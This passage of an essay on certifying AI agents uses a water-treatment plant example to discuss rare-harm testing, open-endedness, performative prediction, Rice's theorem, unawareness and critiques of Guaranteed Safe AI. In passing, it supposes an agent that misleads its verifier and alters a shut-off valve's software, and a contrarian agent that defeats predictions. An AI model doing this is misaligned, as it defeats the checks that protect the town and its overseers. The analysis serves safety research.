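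The monitor detects anything that pushes the level outside the modelled range, including a crack or any other cause that nobody anticipated, which is valuable with an open-ended agent. If the crack only raises a slow inflow from 1 to 2 litres per second, the monitor doesn't trigger, but the proof already allows for that inflow.

Whether the alarm comes early enough depends on the margin and on the measurements. If each gauge reading can be off by half a litre either way, an apparent rise of 3 litres may really be 2, so the monitor has to accept it and may fail to detect the crack in the first second. An alarm from the plant's outlet sensor would come two hours after the bad dose. A monitor can check only what somebody measures, so it would miss a poisonous chemical that leaves every reading normal.

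### Three million trials without harm

Continual validation works best for errors that show up often. For rare harms, the engineers soon run out of trials. The reasoning is the same as for the 3,000 test queries without a serious error. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of harm per trial is below p, they need n independent trials without harm, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

A limit of one harm in a million trials requires about 3 million trials without a single harm. At one trial an hour, that takes 342 years. Spreading the trials across a thousand plants could cut this to about four months, but only if the plants are alike enough to count as one system and don't fail for shared reasons. If one harm occurs, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

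Continual improvement makes the count harder to complete. Whenever the engineers correct the simulator or the developers retrain the agent, the earlier trials become evidence about a somewhat different system. The engineers can carry over the old count only if they can argue that the change didn't make harm more likely. An agent that keeps inventing new kinds of plan causes the same problem even without an update, because a million safe dose changes are little evidence that the first use of the bypass will be safe.

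Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed by testing parts separately. Suppose unsafe water reaches the town only if both the verifier approves a bad plan and an automatic shut-off valve fails. If each failure has a probability below one in a thousand and the two are independent, the probability of both is below one in a million. About 3,700 tests of each part without a failure are enough to support both one-in-a-thousand limits with 95 percent confidence. The engineers can test the valve harmlessly by sending it a false reading of bad water.

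Testing the two safeguards separately reduces the number of tests needed only if they fail independently. If a power cut disables both once in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the limit, and 3,700 tests of each safeguard would probably not reveal the problem. The engineers can look for shared causes such as power supplies, software and sensors. They would also have to consider that the agent might change the valve's control software as part of the same plan that misleads the verifier.

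### Harms that nobody can try

With plans that might poison a town, repeated testing has nowhere to start, because the first trial could be the disaster.

Staged trials help with some of these plans. The engineers could test a new chemical in a beaker, then in a holding tank, and then in the water supplied to 300 volunteer households. If none is harmed, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar households would be. Extending the trial to 3,000 households should then harm at most about 30. Each stage limits the damage the next can do, and the engineers can stop as soon as they see a problem.

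This reasoning treats households as separate trials. If the chemical loosens deposits in a main pipe they all share, either everyone is safe or everyone is exposed, and 300 households count as a single trial. A small trial can also miss a harm that begins only above a certain scale, such as a shortage of chlorine when the whole town switches over. The early stages are informative only if the engineers have reason to think that problems at full scale would also appear at small scale.

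Harms that appear slowly also delay validation. If corroded lead pipes take a year to affect the water, each stage has to last at least a year, however many households take part. An agent that proposes a new plan every week would have submitted about 50 more by the time the first stage ended. The engineers would have to make the agent wait, or let it go ahead on evidence about the parts of the plan they can test safely.

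## Is there proof that no fixed purpose is enough?

Every existing method for certifying a world model leaves some of the agent's plans without a trustworthy answer. Several arguments suggest that no method could avoid this, because an open-ended agent will eventually ask any fixed model a question that the model gets wrong.

Such an argument may not rule out a useful world model, because a model that can't answer every query may still answer a useful subset. An eight-digit calculator can't do every sum, but a shopkeeper can rely on it because her sums are short and the display shows an error when a sum is too long. When an agent chooses the queries, the verifier also has to detect which ones fall outside the subset the model can answer. Otherwise it may approve a plan based on a wrong answer.

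### Surprise by definition

The shortest argument is that an open-ended system is unpredictable by definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give an exact definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T from everything seen up to an earlier time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

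- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning, a less predictable artifact will always come later, but seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense once the observer knows how the static is distributed, and a television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't learnable.

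A certified simulator resembles an observer who has stopped learning, so novelty might seem to guarantee that it fails in the end. But errors can keep growing without ever getting large. Suppose the error is

2 × (1 − ½ᵀ⁻ᵗ) percentage points

The error is 1 point one step ahead, 1.5 points two steps ahead and 1.75 points three steps ahead. This sequence meets both conditions, but the error never reaches 2 points, so a simulator certified to within 2 points would stay adequate forever.

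The definition also concerns a different prediction from the one the verifier has to make. The observer has to predict which artifact comes next, while the verifier is given the plan and has to predict its effects. One of Hughes and colleagues' examples is AlphaGo, whose strategies at the board game Go kept surprising expert players. But a short program containing the rules of Go can determine whether each of AlphaGo's moves is legal and who has won, so that fixed model is complete for its purpose however inventive the player is.

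Novelty needn't involve harm either. The error measure in the definition reflects what the observer finds worth learning. A system that writes ever more surprising poems could be open-ended and harmless. An agent that opens valves at random could flood the plant, even though it may not count as open-ended. The plant's agent is open-ended only in the looser sense that nobody can list its plans. To turn the definition into an argument about safety, somebody would have to measure errors in predicted harm and show that they eventually exceed the tolerance. Learnability would then imply that an updated model does better, which is a reason to keep validating rather than give up.

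Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. They count it as open-ended only for about the first month of training, because its novelty then began to level off. They also worry that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often lack a clear objective that people could adjust. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to steer such a system, but it doesn't show that a checker must misjudge the results.

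### Predictions that the agent can falsify

Suppose the simulator predicts that the agent will choose a high dose in the next hour. If the agent sees the prediction and is free to choose a low dose, it can make the prediction false. If the agent always did the opposite of what was predicted, even a perfect simulator of the plant would predict its choices wrongly.

Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecast can account for this reaction.

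Suppose operators at the plant are more careful when the announced risk is higher, so that the true chance of a breach is 12 percent minus half the announced risk, but never below zero. If the engineers announce 12 percent, the true risk falls to 6 percent. If they announce 8 percent, the true risk is 8 percent, and the forecast is right even though it changed the outcome. Such a *fixed point* must exist whenever the true risk changes continuously with the announced one. If the announced risk is 0 percent, the true risk can't be lower, and if it is 100 percent, the true risk can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some point from 0 to 100 percent.

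*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper studies what happens when people keep retraining a model on the latest outcomes. In the example, the engineers would announce 12, 6, 9 and 7.5 percent in turn, and eventually settle at 8. That final forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning that it fits the outcomes that result when people act on it.

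Retraining doesn't always settle. If the operators react four times as strongly, so that the true risk is 24 percent minus twice the announced risk, the fixed point is still 8 percent. But engineers who start at 9 percent will then announce 6, 12, 0 and 24 percent, and keep alternating between 0 and 24. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys remedies, including a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. If the engineers moved only a quarter of the way towards each new result, they would soon be close to 8 percent.

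A contrarian agent might raise the dose whenever the announced chance of a rise is below 50 percent, and otherwise leave it alone. Its response jumps at 50 percent, so no single forecast is correct. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can still match outcomes on average, however abruptly the outcomes respond, provided that the forecasts don't change the circumstances in which later cases arise. Here the forecaster could announce 49.9 percent half the time and 50.1 percent the other half. The dose would rise half the time, and the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who didn't examine the two numbers separately.

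These forecasts would be useless, though, because they explain none of the agent's behavior, which follows a simple rule. Perdomo shows that this can happen even when forecasts pass a very wide range of calibration tests, and that their error can be at least as large as that of every alternative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise gives an example in which methods that look for stable forecasts end up at the worst one. Fixed points therefore answer Morgenstern's claim about accurate forecasts, but they are little help to a verifier.

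*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a more general limit. Any device that people can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe it belongs to has some question it can't reliably answer. In a deterministic universe, for example, one can ask whether tomorrow's state will be one that follows from the device answering "no" today. If it answers "yes", the correct answer is "no", and vice versa. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does programming in the correct answer. Adding a second device to answer the question the first one can't doesn't help either, because, as *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains, the theorem also applies to the combination.

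This proof is about all possible questions. Wolpert points out that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually care about a particular set of questions. He proves that, under a mild condition, some device can answer every question in a given set. The existence of an unanswerable question therefore doesn't prevent a device from answering the ones that matter, though people may not know how to build it.

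The verifier can even avoid predicting the agent at all. Suppose that after approval the agent may still choose among three doses, with risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 percent, and the limit is 1 percent. The verifier can approve the plan without guessing which dose the agent will pick, because all three are under the limit. A contrarian agent therefore can't invalidate the approval by doing the opposite of what was expected. The shield for the hot-water tank worked this way. If a fourth dose had a risk of 4 percent, the verifier would have to remove it or block the plan, even if the agent would never have chosen that dose.

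This deals with the agent's choices but not with everyone else's. An approval may itself make the operators less watchful, and the verifier has a list of possible doses but not of the operators' possible reactions. It would need a bound on how much worse those reactions could make things. Self-reference neither prevents the engineers from finding such a bound nor helps them find it.

### Programs that no procedure can judge

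The agent's plans can include new control software, and *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, limits what anyone can determine about programs in general. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no inspection procedure can always tell whether a control program for the plant will ever order a dose above 3 milligrams per litre. If one could, it would also tell us whether any program P ever finishes. We could write a control program that first runs P with no access to the pumps and then, if P finishes, orders a dose of 4 milligrams per litre. Inspecting this new program would show whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

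In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider lists incomputability and unverifiability among five limits that make complete control of advanced AI unattainable. Complete control, as used there, means that people can fully predict the AI's actions and that the AI always meets the safety requirements. A verifier doesn't have to provide complete control. It can spend an hour looking for a proof that a program keeps within the dose limit and block the program if it finds none. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a verifier being right every time it approves a program.

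However, the inspection procedure must block infinitely many safe programs. If it blocked only finitely many, the engineers could list them as exceptions and would then have the perfect procedure that the theorem rules out.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because many different programs can do the same job. The engineers can require the agent to write its software in a form that is easy to check, or to submit a proof with it. Checking a written proof always comes to an end, even if the proof was very hard to find, and AI systems can now write very long proofs for a computer to check. For a simple limit on the dose, the engineers can also pass every order through a few lines of code that cap it at 3 milligrams, so that the limit holds whatever the rest of the program does.

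(Strictly speaking, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has a fixed amount, so an inspector could in principle go through all its possible states. With only 100 bits of memory there would already be about 10³⁰ of them.)

Undecidability thus means that no verifier can judge every program correctly, but engineers can still check a large and useful class of programs. They can also tell when a verifier has failed, because it runs out of time without finding a proof.

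### Possibilities nobody thought of

The verifier gets no such warning if a plan has an effect that nobody imagined. It can finish its calculation and wrongly report a low risk because the model leaves out that effect.

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a related problem in 1954. People can't consider the whole world whenever they make a decision, so they use what he called a *small world*, a description that ignores many differences between situations, merging them rather than leaving any out. For example, "the water is safe" and "the water is unsafe" make up a small world. One of them will be true even if a reaction unknown to chemistry spoils the water. The model can therefore cover an unforeseen cause, but the engineers can't work out how likely a given plan is to trigger it.

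Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) ask in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* whether the usual models of knowledge can represent someone who is unaware of a possibility. In their example, a person having a house built hasn't foreseen that city regulations might forbid the driveway. She doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know this.

The usual models begin with a set of possible states of the world. An *event* is the set of states in which something is true, and the model specifies in which states the person knows each event or is unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues propose three requirements:

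- If she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose she is unaware of the regulations, and call this event U. The third requirement implies that she is unaware of U, and the first then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know U. But the second implies that "she doesn't know U" is true in every state, so she fails to know something that is always true.

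That is a problem because these models treat all statements that are true in the same states as one event. If she doesn't know one statement that is always true, she knows none of them, including "either the driveway is allowed or it isn't". If we assume that people know such obvious truths, no one in the model can be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also try the weaker assumption that people know obvious truths about whatever they are aware of. In that case, anyone unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing.

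Several approaches avoid this result. Dekel and colleagues themselves sketch one that adds states as the person perceives them, in which "the city forbids the driveway" is neither true nor false. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) slightly weakens one of the requirements.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that even the usual models can represent unawareness. Some states are in a model only to describe what a person considers possible, and Fritz and Lederman see no reason to impose the three requirements on those states. If the requirements apply only to states that represent real situations, a model with three states can represent a person who is unaware of some things and still knows others.

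Fritz and Lederman then find a new difficulty. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" must be aware of both A and B, and that anyone aware of "not A" must be aware of A. In a standard model, these assumptions imply that a person who is aware of anything is aware of everything. But they think the first assumption is doubtful for some kinds of awareness. A person may be unaware of something because she isn't attending to it, because she lacks the concepts to think of it, or because she can't process it.

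The difference between the first two matters to the engineers. They know what pipes are, so a checklist or a second team might have caught the pipe they left out of the simulator. But a checklist wouldn't have helped a doctor in the 1940s foresee AIDS, another example from Dekel and colleagues.

So these theorems don't prove that formal models must ignore unawareness, and they don't directly address how well a simulator predicts chlorine. But the models that avoid their conclusions represent only the fact that someone has overlooked something, not what it is. The engineers could similarly add a state called "something we haven't thought of". They would have to allow any outcome to follow from it, and would have no particular reason to give it a probability of one in a thousand rather than one in ten.

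This argument weakens a broad certificate more than the earlier ones do, because the affected queries can look exactly like the others. It affects some plans more than others. If the plant has used the same doses on the same route for ten years, that record limits how often even an unimagined effect can have caused visible harm. Conservation of mass also limits the amount of chlorine. A new chemical usually has neither protection.

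### Is the world too complicated to model?

Many engineers would object on more practical grounds that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough to give strong guarantees. This objection challenges the designs of Dalrymple and colleagues. Ammann of ARIA collects several versions of it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

One version is that precise predictions would require detailed measurements of the starting state as well as a good model. Another is that success with software is weak evidence about physical systems. Engineers used formal methods to check the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

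Biology may be harder still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He adds that the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown, and that the models would have to include quantum chemistry.

Ammann replies with the case for conservative envelopes, and adds that a true bound may not require complete measurements at the start. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the safety specification can allow a small probability of harm. Both replies are correct, but they make the modellers' task easier only where somebody can justify the bound.

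Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was adequate for that purpose, since the robot could beat most people, but Ammann notes that there is no certified limit on the error the springs introduce. An occasional lost point is acceptable in table tennis, but a simulation that usually works is not enough for managing a town's water supply.

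Guarantees over short periods are easier to obtain. Ammann describes a version of the Simplex design in which the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still recover the system over the next few steps. This suits a tank that might overflow within seconds, but is less useful for lead pipes that take a year to corrode, because by the time anyone notices the corrosion, the backup controller may be unable to recover the system.

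Modeling people is a further difficulty. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology and, if the answer is to limit AI to tasks that people can formally verify, what share of economically valuable work would be left. Another comment on the same piece calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring a system would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. The question about psychology is much harder to answer than the objection to monitoring, which is mistaken because a monitor checks the assumption on which the guarantee depends.

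Engineers can sometimes avoid the hard modelling by proving something narrower. Predicting whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people may require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds describes. To ensure that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence that isn't on an approved list, engineers instead need to model the machine's controls and how somebody might tamper with them. This is difficult, but it doesn't require a thousand years of microbiology. People still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the machine can't make a new sequence until they approve it.

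The practical objection, unlike the theorems about self-reference and programs, depends on what people currently know, which could change. Ammann expects AI to speed up model building, and AI already helps to establish what follows from a model by writing proofs. But the critics mostly doubt whether the model is right, and for new chemicals or new human reactions, checking that still requires measurements.

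How much is feasible therefore varies by field. Ammann names passenger aviation, railways and automated vehicles as present or near-future applications. In aviation and railways, at least, engineers know the equipment well and have decades of records. An agent that designs drugs or negotiates with suppliers would have much less of its work covered, because many important consequences depend on bodies and people that nobody can yet model within useful bounds.
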